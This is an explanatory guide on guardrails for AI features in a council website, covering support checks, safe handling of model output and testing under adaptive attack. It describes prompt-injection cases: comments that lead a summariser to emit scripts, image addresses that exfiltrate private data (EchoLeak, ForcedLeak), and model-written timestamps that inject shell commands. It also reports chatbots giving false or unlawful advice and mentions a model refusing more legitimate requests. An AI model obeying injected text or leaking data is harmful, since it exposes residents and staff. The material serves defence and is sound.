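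A support check compares a reply with the passages the site retrieved for it. A language model splits the reply into claims, each short enough to be simply right or wrong. It then labels each claim as supported by the passages, contradicted by them or not mentioned in them. Ordinary code turns these labels into a score.

Suppose the chatbot replies, "The recycling centre is open on Sundays from 10 to 4 and takes garden waste free of charge." The reply contains four claims: the centre opens on Sundays, its hours are 10 to 4, it takes garden waste, and it charges nothing. If the retrieved passages support the first three and don't mention a charge, the score is 3/4, or 0.75.

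An average can hide a serious mistake. A reply with nine supported claims and one invented fee scores 0.9, higher than the reply about garden waste, although the fee may matter more to the resident than everything else. A stricter rule requires support for every claim, but then the checker's mistakes add up, as they do when a site runs several input checks. If the checker wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims and its errors are independent, it will flag about 8% of sound replies with four claims and 18% of those with ten.

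The council would have to measure these errors on its own pages, but assumed rates can illustrate their scale. Suppose the chatbot gives 10,000 replies a month and 5% of the replies contain an unsupported claim. If the check catches 80% of those replies and flags 8% of the sound ones, it will stop 400 bad replies, miss 100 and wrongly stop 760 good ones. About a third of its alarms are real, compared with 1 in 12 for the input filter, because unsupported claims are far more common than attacks in this example.

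The team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, weighed similar trade-offs when it added a check on generated answers. According to *Output guardrails* (2024), testers trying to provoke bad answers had exposed problems that the team didn't think better instructions could fix. The team considered a separate model call for each check but combined them in a single call because it was faster and cheaper. This made decisions harder to trace, and the longer instructions might fail. The team was particularly worried about false positives. It was willing to accept missed problems for the time being because only a closed group would use the pilot.

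Checking whether the retrieved passages support a reply doesn't always require a model. Code can extract every price, date and time from the reply and confirm that each one appears in those passages. This would catch an invented fee of £12, but it would miss an error where the model gave the real £12 fee for a bulky collection as the fee for garden waste.

A reply can also be wrong even when the retrieved text supports it. The check passes a wrong reply if it is based on an out-of-date council page, or on a comment in which a resident wrongly states that the centre is closed on Sundays. The check can also flag a correct reply if the search misses the page that supports it.

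### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. According to the reply, a customer who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt relied on the reply, bought two tickets for about 1,630 Canadian dollars and applied for a refund. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused to pay.

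In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate (Rivers, 2024). It ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that customers could find the correct rule elsewhere on its website. The tribunal found that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't. This was a small claim in one Canadian province, so it doesn't settle the law elsewhere, but it suggests that a link to the right page won't necessarily protect a site's owner.

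An input filter would not have blocked the question, which was polite and on topic. A filter for personal data or abuse would have passed the reply too. A support check that compared the reply with the linked page would have had a good chance of catching the claim about refunds, because the page directly contradicted it.

That assumes the check used the right page. Air Canada didn't disclose how its chatbot worked, and the chatbot may not have used a language model. If the chatbot had stored the wrong rule as a fixed answer, or retrieved it from an outdated document, the answer would have passed a check against that text. To catch the error, Air Canada would have had to choose one page as the authority on refunds and compare every answer about them with it.

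### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners understand local rules. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised it would provide information from more than 2,000 city web pages. In March 2024, The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* reported that the chatbot gave answers that would lead people to break the law, including that employers could take their workers' tips.

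Futurism's *Mamdani Is Shutting Down NYC's Disastrous AI Chatbot* quotes the chatbot's answer about tips, which accurately described the rules on reporting them but then concluded that an employer is "therefore" allowed to take a portion. A check that judged the reply as a whole might have passed it, because much of its wording matched a city page. Splitting the reply into claims would have separated the reporting rule, which the page supported, from the unsupported conclusion.

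Another wrong answer was that a shop could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. If the search had retrieved that law, a support check could have found the contradiction. Otherwise, only a strict check that blocks every unsupported claim would have stopped the answer, because a lenient one blocks only contradictions. A topic filter for legal advice would have stopped both wrong answers, but it would also have blocked most of the questions the city built the chatbot to answer.

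The city kept the chatbot online and added warnings. The City (2024) quotes one that told users to "always double-check its information" and not to treat replies as legal advice. Such a warning leaves the checking to business owners, and those who need the chatbot probably can't recognize a wrong answer about tips. The city also restricted the questions the chatbot would answer, but it reportedly continued to give harmful or incorrect guidance (TechRadar, *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York's 'functionally unusable' business*).

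In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it was costing around half a million dollars. VICE's *NYC's New Mayor Is Killing the City's Faulty, Sketchy Chatbot* reports that the chatbot's page now has only a notice that the test has ended and a link to the city's main website.

In October 2026, Mamdani's administration proposed a rule for companies that use chatbots for customer service. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that companies would have to disclose the chatbot, avoid repeatedly giving irrelevant or incorrect information, and let customers talk to a person instead. Access to a person would also make a strict support check more acceptable. When the check stops a reply about garden waste, the council's chatbot can show the relevant page and the switchboard number, so the resident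 can still phone for an answer if the reply was wrongly blocked.

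## Displaying and executing model output safely

Model output can be accurate, contain no private information and still do harm, because browsers and servers act on some text instead of displaying it. For example, an accurate summary of residents' comments may end with a script, and a filter that checks the summary's meaning could easily pass it.

A site should therefore handle every reply as if an unknown visitor had written it. Content management systems already handle comments this way, removing any scripts before display. Developers may forget to do the same with a model's reply because it comes from a company the site pays, often at the request of a trusted editor. But residents whose comments were in the model's context may also have influenced the reply.

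### From a comment to an editor's browser

Suppose a comment on the council's parking page contains a prompt injection aimed at the comment summariser. Other visitors see only some odd text, because the site filters comments before displaying them. When an editor asks for a summary, the site sends the comments to the model, which follows the injection and adds a script to the end of its summary. If the site puts the summary into the editor's page without filtering it, the editor's browser runs the script.

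The script then has the editor's access to the site. It can read the draft on next year's parking charges and change published pages in the editor's name. The secret value that protects against forged requests from other websites doesn't stop the script, because it runs on the council's own page and can read the value there. If an administrator opened the summary, the script could create an administrator account for the attacker.

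Removing scripts from the comments before the model reads them isn't enough. A comment can describe a script in ordinary words, which a filter for script tags won't catch, and the model can then write the script itself.

In July 2026, Drupal fixed a flaw of this kind in version 1.1.3 of a module that analyses how pages will do in search engines. According to Drupal's *AI SEO/GEO Analyzer* (2026), the module sent a page and its comments to a language model, converted the reply to HTML and stored it as a report for privileged users. It did not run the HTML through Drupal's filters, so a prompt injection in a comment could place a script in the report. Drupal rated the flaw 13 out of 25, or "moderately critical".

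Prompt injection doesn't work every time, which the advisory counts as a mitigating factor, but this gives a stored report little protection. Suppose an injection succeeds in 5% of reports and the site generates a new report on the page every week. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 weeks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The attacker only has to post the comment once, and a script in a stored report runs for everyone who opens it.

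*Drupal Advisories Flag Unsupported Projects, SQL Injection, and AI-Generated HTML*, from the Drupal news site The DropTimes, notes that the advisory doesn't treat AI output as inherently unsafe. Comments aren't inherently unsafe either, and a site can safely display them once it has filtered them. The problem was that the module skipped a filter that every Drupal site already has.

### Web pages

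If a reply should contain only plain text, the site can encode it by replacing the characters that have a special meaning in HTML with codes that the browser displays as ordinary characters. For example, "<" becomes "&amp;lt;", so the browser shows a bracket instead of starting a new element. This works on any reply, so nobody has to recognize an attack. But the right encoding depends on where the text goes, because other characters are dangerous inside a script or a link's address. The council's developer should put replies only in parts of the page meant for ordinary text.

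Encoding also removes formatting. Models usually write in Markdown, which marks bold text with asterisks and lists with hyphens, and the site converts it to HTML. To keep the formatting, the site can filter the HTML against a list of allowed attributes and elements, such as paragraphs, bold text, lists and links, and remove everything else.

The site has to filter model output after converting it from Markdown to HTML. Markdown can include raw HTML, and the conversion creates more, so a filter that runs earlier checks different text from what the browser receives. A chatbot that streams its replies should filter all the text received so far each time more arrives, because the start and end of a dangerous element may arrive separately.

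A list of allowed elements is safer than a list of banned ones, such as the patterns for script tags and event handlers in Drupal's prompt safety recipe. Browsers have many ways to run a script, and a ban has to cover all of them. An incomplete list of allowed elements usually only removes formatting, so that a table of opening hours, for example, appears as plain text.

WordPress and Drupal both include filters of this kind, but their usual settings may be too permissive for a model's reply. WordPress's standard list of allowed HTML for posts includes images. Single-site installations also don't filter what editors save, so if an editor saves a summary containing a script into a page, the script stays there. The plugin that produced the summary therefore has to filter it first, regardless of who requested it.

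Filtering a reply each time the site displays it is better than filtering it once when saving it, because later improvements to the filter then also cover old replies. A fix that filters only new reports does not remove any script already saved in old ones. The only step listed in the advisory for the SEO module is installing the update. A cautious owner would also delete the old reports and regenerate them.

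A content security policy adds a second layer of protection. The site sends the policy with each page, and the browser loads scripts, images and other material only from the sources the policy lists. The policy can also block scripts written directly into the page, as injected scripts usually are.

Many plugins write scripts into pages, so a strict policy can break an ordinary CMS. The site can mark each genuine script with a random value that changes every time the page loads, so that the browser ignores scripts without it, but every plugin has to support this. Some owners instead allow all scripts written into the page, including any that an attacker inserts. The council could apply a strict policy only to the screen that shows summaries, or display each summary in a sandboxed frame, a part of the page in which the browser runs no scripts.

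### Images and links

A reply can also leak private information without a script. An editor might ask the staff assistant to compare the draft on parking charges with the published page, and the assistant might read a comment containing an injection as it does so. If the assistant follows the injection, its reply may include an image on the attacker's server, with next year's charges in the image's address. The editor's browser requests the image as soon as the reply appears, and the attacker finds the charges in the server's log. Moving private data to a place the attacker can read is called exfiltration.

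The image doesn't have to exist, and the editor may notice nothing or only a broken picture. A web address can hold 2,000 characters, and 150 telephone numbers of 11 digits, each followed by a comma, need only 1,800 (150 × 12), so a single image's address could contain the whole staff telephone list. Deleting the part of the address after a question mark, where websites usually put such data, doesn't solve the problem, because the rest of the address can contain text too.

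A link is less dangerous because someone normally has to click it. But its text can be "See the full parking charges" while its address contains the confidential draft. Some chat programs also fetch links automatically to show a preview, so if the editor pastes the reply into a staff chat, the draft may leak before anyone clicks.

The simplest defence is not to load images from replies. The council's chatbot can answer questions about bins without pictures, so its list of allowed elements can leave images out. If a reply needs a picture, the model can return the ID of an image in the site's media library, and the site's code can look up the image's address.

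Links can work the same way. The model marks a sentence as based on passage 3, and the site's code adds a link to the page that passage came from. If the model cites a passage number that doesn't match any search result, the code leaves the link out. Because the model never writes a URL, it can't put private data in one.

Some features need to link to other websites, such as a government page about parking appeals. The site can check each address against a list of approved destinations. It has to extract the host name from the address and compare the whole name, because a search for "council.example" would also accept "council.example.attacker.example", which belongs to somebody else.

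A content security policy can enforce a similar list for images, but it doesn't control where a link leads when someone clicks it. Because the browser enforces the policy, it also doesn't cover requests made by the server, such as when an automator downloads an image from an address that a model supplied. The server needs its own list for those requests.

### EchoLeak and ForcedLeak

Two attacks from 2025 show how a list of trusted destinations can fail. In June, researchers at Aim Security, which sells protection for AI systems, published EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents.

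The attack began with an email from outside the company. When an employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email together with confidential material, and its reply put some of that material into an image's address. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its replies, but missed those written in a less common Markdown style. The content security policy then allowed the browser to request the image because its address belonged to a Microsoft service. That service could fetch other addresses on a user's behalf, and it passed the request on to the attacker's server.

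The policy worked as written. Microsoft had assumed that data sent to one of its own services would stay with Microsoft, but the service forwarded requests to other websites. The browser couldn't block the forwarded request, because Microsoft's server sent it. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said it knew of no victims among its customers.

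Noma Security, which also sells protection for AI systems, published the ForcedLeak vulnerability in September. It affected Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records. The researchers put a prompt injection into a public enquiry form like those on many company websites. When an employee asked an agent about the enquiry, the agent also looked up other people's contact details and placed them in the address of an image.

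Salesforce's content security policy allowed the image because its list of trusted destinations included an old domain associated with the company. The domain had expired, and the researchers bought it for about five dollars. The list was correct when Salesforce wrote it, but it was safe only as long as the domain kept the same owner.

Salesforce took back control of the domain and, in September 2025, began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for Agentforce's output. This closed the route the researchers had used, but the protection still depends on someone keeping the list up to date.

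The council can avoid both problems more easily than Microsoft or Salesforce, because it needs far fewer destinations. It can list only websites it controls, record when each domain's registration expires and remove any service that forwards requests. It should also leave out public services where anyone can open an account, such as file hosts and visitor statistics services. An attacker could open an account at one of these and may be able to read the requests sent there, even though the host name is on the list and still belongs to the company that runs the service.

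### Server commands

Some features pass a model's reply to another program on the server. Drupal's AI Automators, for example, can process videos with a program called ffmpeg. The model supplies timestamps for parts of the video, and the site's code puts them into an ffmpeg command.

Before March 2025, the module sent that command through a shell, a program that interprets text as commands, without making the text safe. Some characters end one shell command and start another. Drupal (2025) warned that an attacker could use this to run any command on the server. Such a command could do far more damage than a script in an editor's browser, because it may be able to read the database password and every file the website can read.

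Drew Webber, the member of Drupal's security team who found the flaw, later described two ways to exploit it. The DropTimes' *Security Advisory*, an AI-assisted summary of his post, reports that an attacker could use prompt injection to make the model write harmful text in a timestamp, or could put the text in the name of an uploaded file. The file name did not come from the model, so a filter on the model's replies would have missed it.

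A developer can prevent this by keeping the command separate from the data. The site's code chooses the program and its options, and passes the timestamp as a single argument without using a shell. If the code has to use a shell, PHP's `escapeshellarg()` quotes the value so that the shell treats it as one argument. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection in a similar way.

A value passed as a single argument may still be invalid. For example, a program may read a value that begins with a hyphen as an option and behave differently. The site should also check that a timestamp has the form HH:MM:SS and falls within the length of the video. For a one-hour video, this leaves about 3,600 possible values, one for each second, so a misled model could still pick the wrong moment but couldn't change the command.

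Uploaded files can have almost any name, so a strict format is harder to impose. The site can instead save each file under a name it generates and use only that name in commands. It can also run ffmpeg under an account that can access only the video folder, which limits the damage if another check fails.

The flaw was in optional automator types, and exploiting it required a user account. Drupal rated it "critical", at 15 out of 25, and classed vulnerable configurations as uncommon. Version 1.0.5 of the AI module fixes it, along with a separate weakness in how the automators handled stored data. Drupal (2025) reported that this second weakness could let an attacker delete files or possibly run commands, but only in combination with another flaw.

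Sources give different identification numbers for these two problems. The DropTimes lists the command flaw as CVE-2025-3169, which is missing a digit. OSV's *CVE-2025-31692* (2025) has the full number and links it to Drupal's advisory, SA-CONTRIB-2025-021. stack.watch's *Drupal Artificial Intelligence* labels both CVE-2025-31692 and CVE-2025-31693 as command injection, but The DropTimes uses CVE-2025-31693 for the stored-data weakness. Version 1.0.5 fixes both problems, so owners can ignore the discrepancy when checking whether a site is safe.

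The same mistake occurs in software unrelated to AI. Drupal's *Inline Entity Form Dialog* (2026), a list of advisories from September and October, includes a critical flaw in the Cloud module, which passed users' text to shell commands. It also includes a flaw in AI CKEditor, a module that lets editors fill in or replace text with AI. Some of the module's rules handled text unsafely in Twig, the language Drupal uses for page templates. Twig runs instructions in a template as it builds the page, and an attacker could use such instructions to extract confidential system data.

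Drupal doesn't specify whether the dangerous text in AI CKEditor came from a model, an editor or someone else, but the defence is the same in each case. The site's code should use a fixed template and insert the text as a value, so that Twig displays any instructions in the text instead of running them. In the same month, Webform, a Drupal module for building forms, had a similar flaw that didn't involve AI. Visitors' answers to a form could become part of a template.

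### Drupal's series of fixes

Drupal's advisory on the command flaw was the first in a series about output from its AI module. The next, in December 2025, was about replies that the module displayed without sufficient filtering. Drupal listed every version before 1.0.7 as affected, so site owners who had updated to 1.0.5 in March to fix the command flaw were still exposed to harmful scripts. Drupal reported that the scripts could affect every configuration of the module, whereas the command flaw affected only uncommon ones.

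In March 2026, Drupal fixed another problem in the module and four of its submodules: AI Automators, AI Translate, AI API Explorer and AI Content Suggestions. These can ask a model for HTML or Markdown and preview it in the browser. Drupal warned that displaying the result could expose "secret communications" from the context of the request. An image whose URL contains private text could cause this, although the advisory doesn't describe the mechanism. The versions fixed in December, 1.0.7, 1.1.7 and 1.2.4, were all vulnerable. Drupal didn't issue a new 1.0 release, so sites using that series had to move to 1.1.11.

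The severity of this flaw is uncertain. Drupal scored it 11 out of 25, the lowest in the series, and considered it complex to exploit. OSV's *CVE-2026-3573* (2026) rates it 7.5 out of 10, which is high, with low complexity and no user action required. That rating is hard to reconcile with a leak that happens when someone previews a reply in a browser. Drupal's description is more specific, so its rating is probably the better guide.

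In June, Drupal published another advisory about the same four submodules, repeating the warning about secret communications and adding that a preview could also run a script. Both 1.1.11 and 1.2.12, the versions that fixed the March flaw, were vulnerable, so an owner who had installed every update up to and including March's still had unsafe previews three months later. The March update may have left open some of the ways a preview could load outside material, or Webber, who reported the June flaw, may have found a new one. The advisories don't contain enough detail to tell.

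The AI SEO/GEO Analyzer flaw, which followed in July, was in a separate module with its own code for displaying reports. According to its advisory, owners should update that module, not the AI module.

| Date | Where the output went | Drupal's risk score, out of 25 | Fixed versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Server commands | 15 | 1.0.5 |
| December 2025 | Replies in the browser | 13 | 1.0.7, 1.1.7, 1.2.4 |
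| March 2026 | Previews, including those in four submodules | 11 | 1.1.11, 1.2.12 |
| June 2026 | Previews, including those in the same submodules | 14 | 1.2.17, 1.3.8, 1.4.3 |
| July 2026 | Stored reports in AI SEO/GEO Analyzer | 13 | 1.1.3 of that module |

More flaws in the AI module became public in October 2026. On 22 October, stack.watch lists a stored XSS flaw with a low severity of 3.1 out of 10. On 30 October, it lists five more XSS flaws with severities from 5.5 to 7.1, along with the cached-data flaw in AI Search. The affected ranges of all six XSS flaws include June's fixed versions. The records don't show whether the scripts came from a model's reply or from somewhere else, such as a setting or a field that a user filled in, so these flaws don't prove that the earlier fixes for model output had failed again.

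Another record from 30 October describes "resource injection", in which an attacker manipulates the address or other identifier a program uses to find a resource. OSV uses the same label for the March 2026 flaw in previews. The October flaw may also involve outside material in a reply, but the label is too broad to confirm this. Its severity is 3.7, about half that of the March flaw.

The version ranges that stack.watch gives for the flaws of 30 October, like its range for the cached-data flaw, don't make clear which releases are safe. But the site lists June's flaw in the same way, as affecting versions "to 1.4.3", and Drupal's advisory confirms that 1.4.3 contains the fix. If the October ranges follow the same convention, 1.4.11 and 1.5.2 are safe. However, the title of one October record gives "<1.4.12", so an owner who wants to be certain can install a later release.

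stack.watch counts 14 vulnerabilities in the module in 2026, compared with two in 2025, and eight of the 14 are XSS flaws. This doesn't necessarily mean that the module became less safe. The count goes by the date of the record, so it includes the flaw that Drupal fixed in December 2025. It also depends on how hard people look. Webber reported four of the five flaws in the table, and Drupal classed the exploitation of all five as theoretical.

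The repeated fixes suggest that different parts of the module prepared replies for display in different ways. A developer can make such mistakes less likely by sending every reply through one shared function that filters the HTML and removes outside images. Correcting that function protects the chatbot, the summariser and every preview at once. But a CMS can't force other plugins to use the function. Before installing an AI plugin, the council's developer should find each place where the plugin displays a reply and check that the reply goes through the site's filter.

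## Testing guardrails beyond the demonstration

In a demonstration, a plugin's developer might show the council a chatbot that answers five questions about bins, refuses to give medical advice and blocks an obvious prompt injection. The developer chose the questions, the demonstration site contains only tidy pages, and nobody repeats a test. Some of the faults in Drupal's guardrails could easily have gone unnoticed in such a demonstration. The topic filter missed "Legal Advice" because of the capital letters, but only on some runs. The pattern check let every reply through but still blocked users' messages.

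### Ordinary use, unusual use and attack

The council needs to know whether the chatbot answers everyday questions, whether it handles honest questions that nobody planned for, and whether a determined attacker can misuse it. The council should report these three results separately, because a combined score can hide a poor result. For example, a chatbot that correctly handles 99% of 950 everyday questions but only half of 50 unplanned ones scores 96.6% overall.

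The best material for testing ordinary use is questions residents have asked, with answers the responsible department has approved. When staff invent questions, they tend to use the website's words, such as "bulky waste collection", where a resident would ask who can take away an old sofa.

Unusual but honest use includes other languages, very long pages, and subjects that resemble something a filter should stop. A resident might ask in Polish about a 200-page planning report. The council's page about fake parking fines may quote the scammers' message, and a question about throwing away insulin needles may set off the check for medical advice. Making a feature more resistant to attack can make it handle such requests worse. Anthropic reports that in cybersecurity tests in its programming tool, its Claude Sonnet 5 model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but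 also refused more legitimate ones.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the defence. If the site blocks a comment, the attacker rewords it and posts it again. A fixed list of known attacks can't measure resistance to this, because the tester moves on to the next item when an attack is blocked instead of revising it.

### What repeated attempts do

If each attack succeeds with probability p and the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of n attacks succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, this chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, for 100 attacks and 95% for 300. A filter that stops 99 out of 100 attacks in a demonstration may therefore let one through within an afternoon of repeated attacks.

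Real attempts aren't independent. Attempts against one site all meet the same model, instructions and filters, so if one fails, similar ones probably will too. In an extreme case, 49 of every 50 sites block every attempt, and each attempt on the fiftieth has a 50% chance of success. A single attempt on a randomly chosen site still has a 1% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on that site succeeds is only about 2%, the chance of having picked the weak site.

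The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, a strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The measured rates are lower, but this gives the council little reassurance because it doesn't know whether its own site is one of the weak ones.

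Learning has the opposite effect. Suppose an attacker's chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt because the attacker learns something from every refusal. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 43%, compared with 10% if the attacker learned nothing. Once an attack has worked, it will probably keep working until the site changes.

Some attackers don't care which site they break into. If someone sends one attempt to each of 1,000 sites and the average success rate is 1%, the expected number of successes is 10, whether or not the attempts are independent.

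### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Developers often test their defences with a fixed list of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The original tests had found attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

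The table shows how seven of the defences performed on simulated office work, such as handling messages and travel plans, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model. The automated attacker had up to 800 attempts at each scenario.

| Defence | How it works | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off part of the text with delimiters | 75% | 28% | 99% |
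| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI | Classifier | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| Model Armor | Google's filtering service | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 39% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard would look perfect in a demonstration that used the fixed attack, but the adaptive attack succeeded against it in 71% of scenarios. It was still the most resistant defence in the table, though it nearly halved the ordinary work that the agent completed. PromptGuard had little effect on either ordinary work or attacks. The fixed attack can also mislead when there is no filter, since it never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, while the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

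The other five defences did no better. Adaptive attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, succeeded 96% of the time, up from a reported 2%. They succeeded every time against StruQ, another such model, and Data Sentinel, a detector that relies on a secret phrase. They also succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers. Both are defences against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to produce something its operator forbids.

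These conditions favoured the automated attacker, which had access to the classifiers' confidence scores. A visitor to the council's site would see at most that the site had blocked a message. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants didn't know which defence they faced, though they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The automated attacker succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and the participants tried, and at least one participant succeeded in all 29.

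The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones resist injection better, so these percentages probably overstate the danger to a site that uses a current model. The gap between the last two columns is a more durable finding because it comes from how people test.

### Prompt-injection results in 2026 system cards

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. The table shows the results with extended thinking turned on.

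| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing computer code | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 of 129 scenarios |

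The first two percentages are similar, but they don't show how unevenly the successful attacks were spread across scenarios. If every attempt had had the same independent 0.56% chance of success, about 27 of the 40 coding scenarios would have been broken instead of 13. In the second setting, every success came in a single scenario, where about 1 attempt in 13 worked, and the other 13 scenarios withstood 200 attempts each. The council should ask for both the success rate per attempt and the number of scenarios broken, since a low average may conceal one page or tool that an attacker can exploit reliably.

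The Decoder covered the browsing result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is strong evidence of improvement, but a tester would still see that result 5% of the time if 2.3% of such scenarios were vulnerable. The result also depends on filters in Anthropic's own products. A Drupal site that sends text to the model through a plugin probably wouldn't have those filters, so the column for the model alone is the better guide.

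Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, because real attackers can seldom practise on the exact target and repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. However, the coding test favours Opus 5 in one way, because the automated attacker had learned on earlier models. An attacker who adapted to Opus 5 itself might do better. Anthropic hadn't yet set up its usual contest in which people attack the newest model directly.

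The card also compares models on a Gray Swan benchmark that allows 15 attempts. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, Muse Spark in 16.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 43.9%. Anthropic published these figures about its own competitors, but if they are roughly right, switching from one current model to another could make a site about 20 times easier to attack, even with the same guardrails.

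OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, the company's newest in autumn 2026, resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%. This is an average per attempt. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 19% of the time. For jailbreaks, OpenAI uses a stricter measure, in which the model passes only if it withstands all n attempts.

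The attacks in the injection test came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also used to train the earlier GPT-5.6 models. Astra's training continued that approach, so the score may partly reflect familiarity with one attacker. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models pass almost every case in them.

Attack results vary greatly between settings. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attack attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, attackers had broken through 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. Neither setting is a content management system, so published figures can help the council choose a model but can't replace a test on its own pages and tools.

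### The dispute over filters

Specialists disagree about how far to rely on filters. In his December 2025 article for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C wrote that current models enforce no security boundary inside a prompt. A security boundary lets only permitted requests through, however often or cleverly someone tries to get past it. A permission check can be such a boundary, but a classifier can't, because an attacker can search for inputs it misclassifies. David C advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who can explain how they reduce it. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

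Anthropic argues for layered filters. Its strongest set combines a filter on the text that tools return with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. The best evidence for this is the browsing test of Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Attackers broke the model in 81 of 129 scenarios without the filters and in one with them. But when Opus 4.8 operated a computer with only the filter on incoming text, the share of successful attempts fell only from 7.1% to 5.1%. The number of broken scenarios rose from 7 to 8 out of 14, though that increase could be due to chance.

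Part of the disagreement is about what a filter is for. Its supporters want to make attacks take more effort. If attempts are independent, Opus 5's coding figures imply that an attacker would need about 123 attempts for an even chance of success against the model alone and about 385 with the filter. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the typical successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro took 13 attempts without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. The researchers found that combining several filters didn't solve the problem, but they still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated and opportunistic attackers.

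Tripling the number of attempts an attacker needs helps only if each attempt takes time or risks detection. Attacking the council's clerk is slow because each attempt requires a new comment, which moderators may notice, and the attacker must then wait for the clerk's agent to open the page. The visitor chatbot answers immediately and for free, so an attacker can keep trying unless the site limits how many questions each visitor can ask.

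Open-source software further weakens the argument from cost. An attacker can download Drupal, its AI modules and the prompt safety recipe, build a close copy of the council's site, and practise there unseen. The copy wouldn't be exact, because the attacker wouldn't know the instructions the council wrote for its chatbot. Still, the council might receive only the attempt that worked on the copy, so it shouldn't count on seeing many failed attempts first.

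PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. Filters are therefore useful but limited. The council should decide what each feature may read and do as if the filter didn't exist, then add the filter to reduce incidents. A 99% score for a supplier's classifier doesn't justify giving the agent access to bank details.

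### How the British government tested GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions using guidance on the British government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS) built the first prototype in July 2023 and later released the chatbot to the public through the GOV.UK app. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* gives the launch date as 14 May 2026.

*The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service (GDS), 2024) describes five early phases of the experiment. The first three involved only staff and included a red-teaming exercise in which colleagues from across government tried to make the system misbehave. A dozen users then tried the system, and GDS later invited 1,000 people to a private pilot. GDS also removed pages containing personal data from the system and screened users' questions for personal data.

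Nearly 70% of the 157 people who answered a survey found the responses useful, but the pilot exposed problems that a demonstration would probably have missed. The chatbot sometimes couldn't answer because a page was too long. It also invented information, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users dismissed the risk of mistakes because they trusted the GOV.UK name, and a council's residents might do the same.

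In November 2024, the Government Digital Service (GDS) began a trial of GOV.UK Chat on selected business pages. In *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), GDS acknowledged that testers had already jailbroken the system internally. GDS had strengthened its guardrails and taken advice from the government's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, but warned that jailbreaks were still possible. Its *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) also warns that inappropriate replies are still possible.

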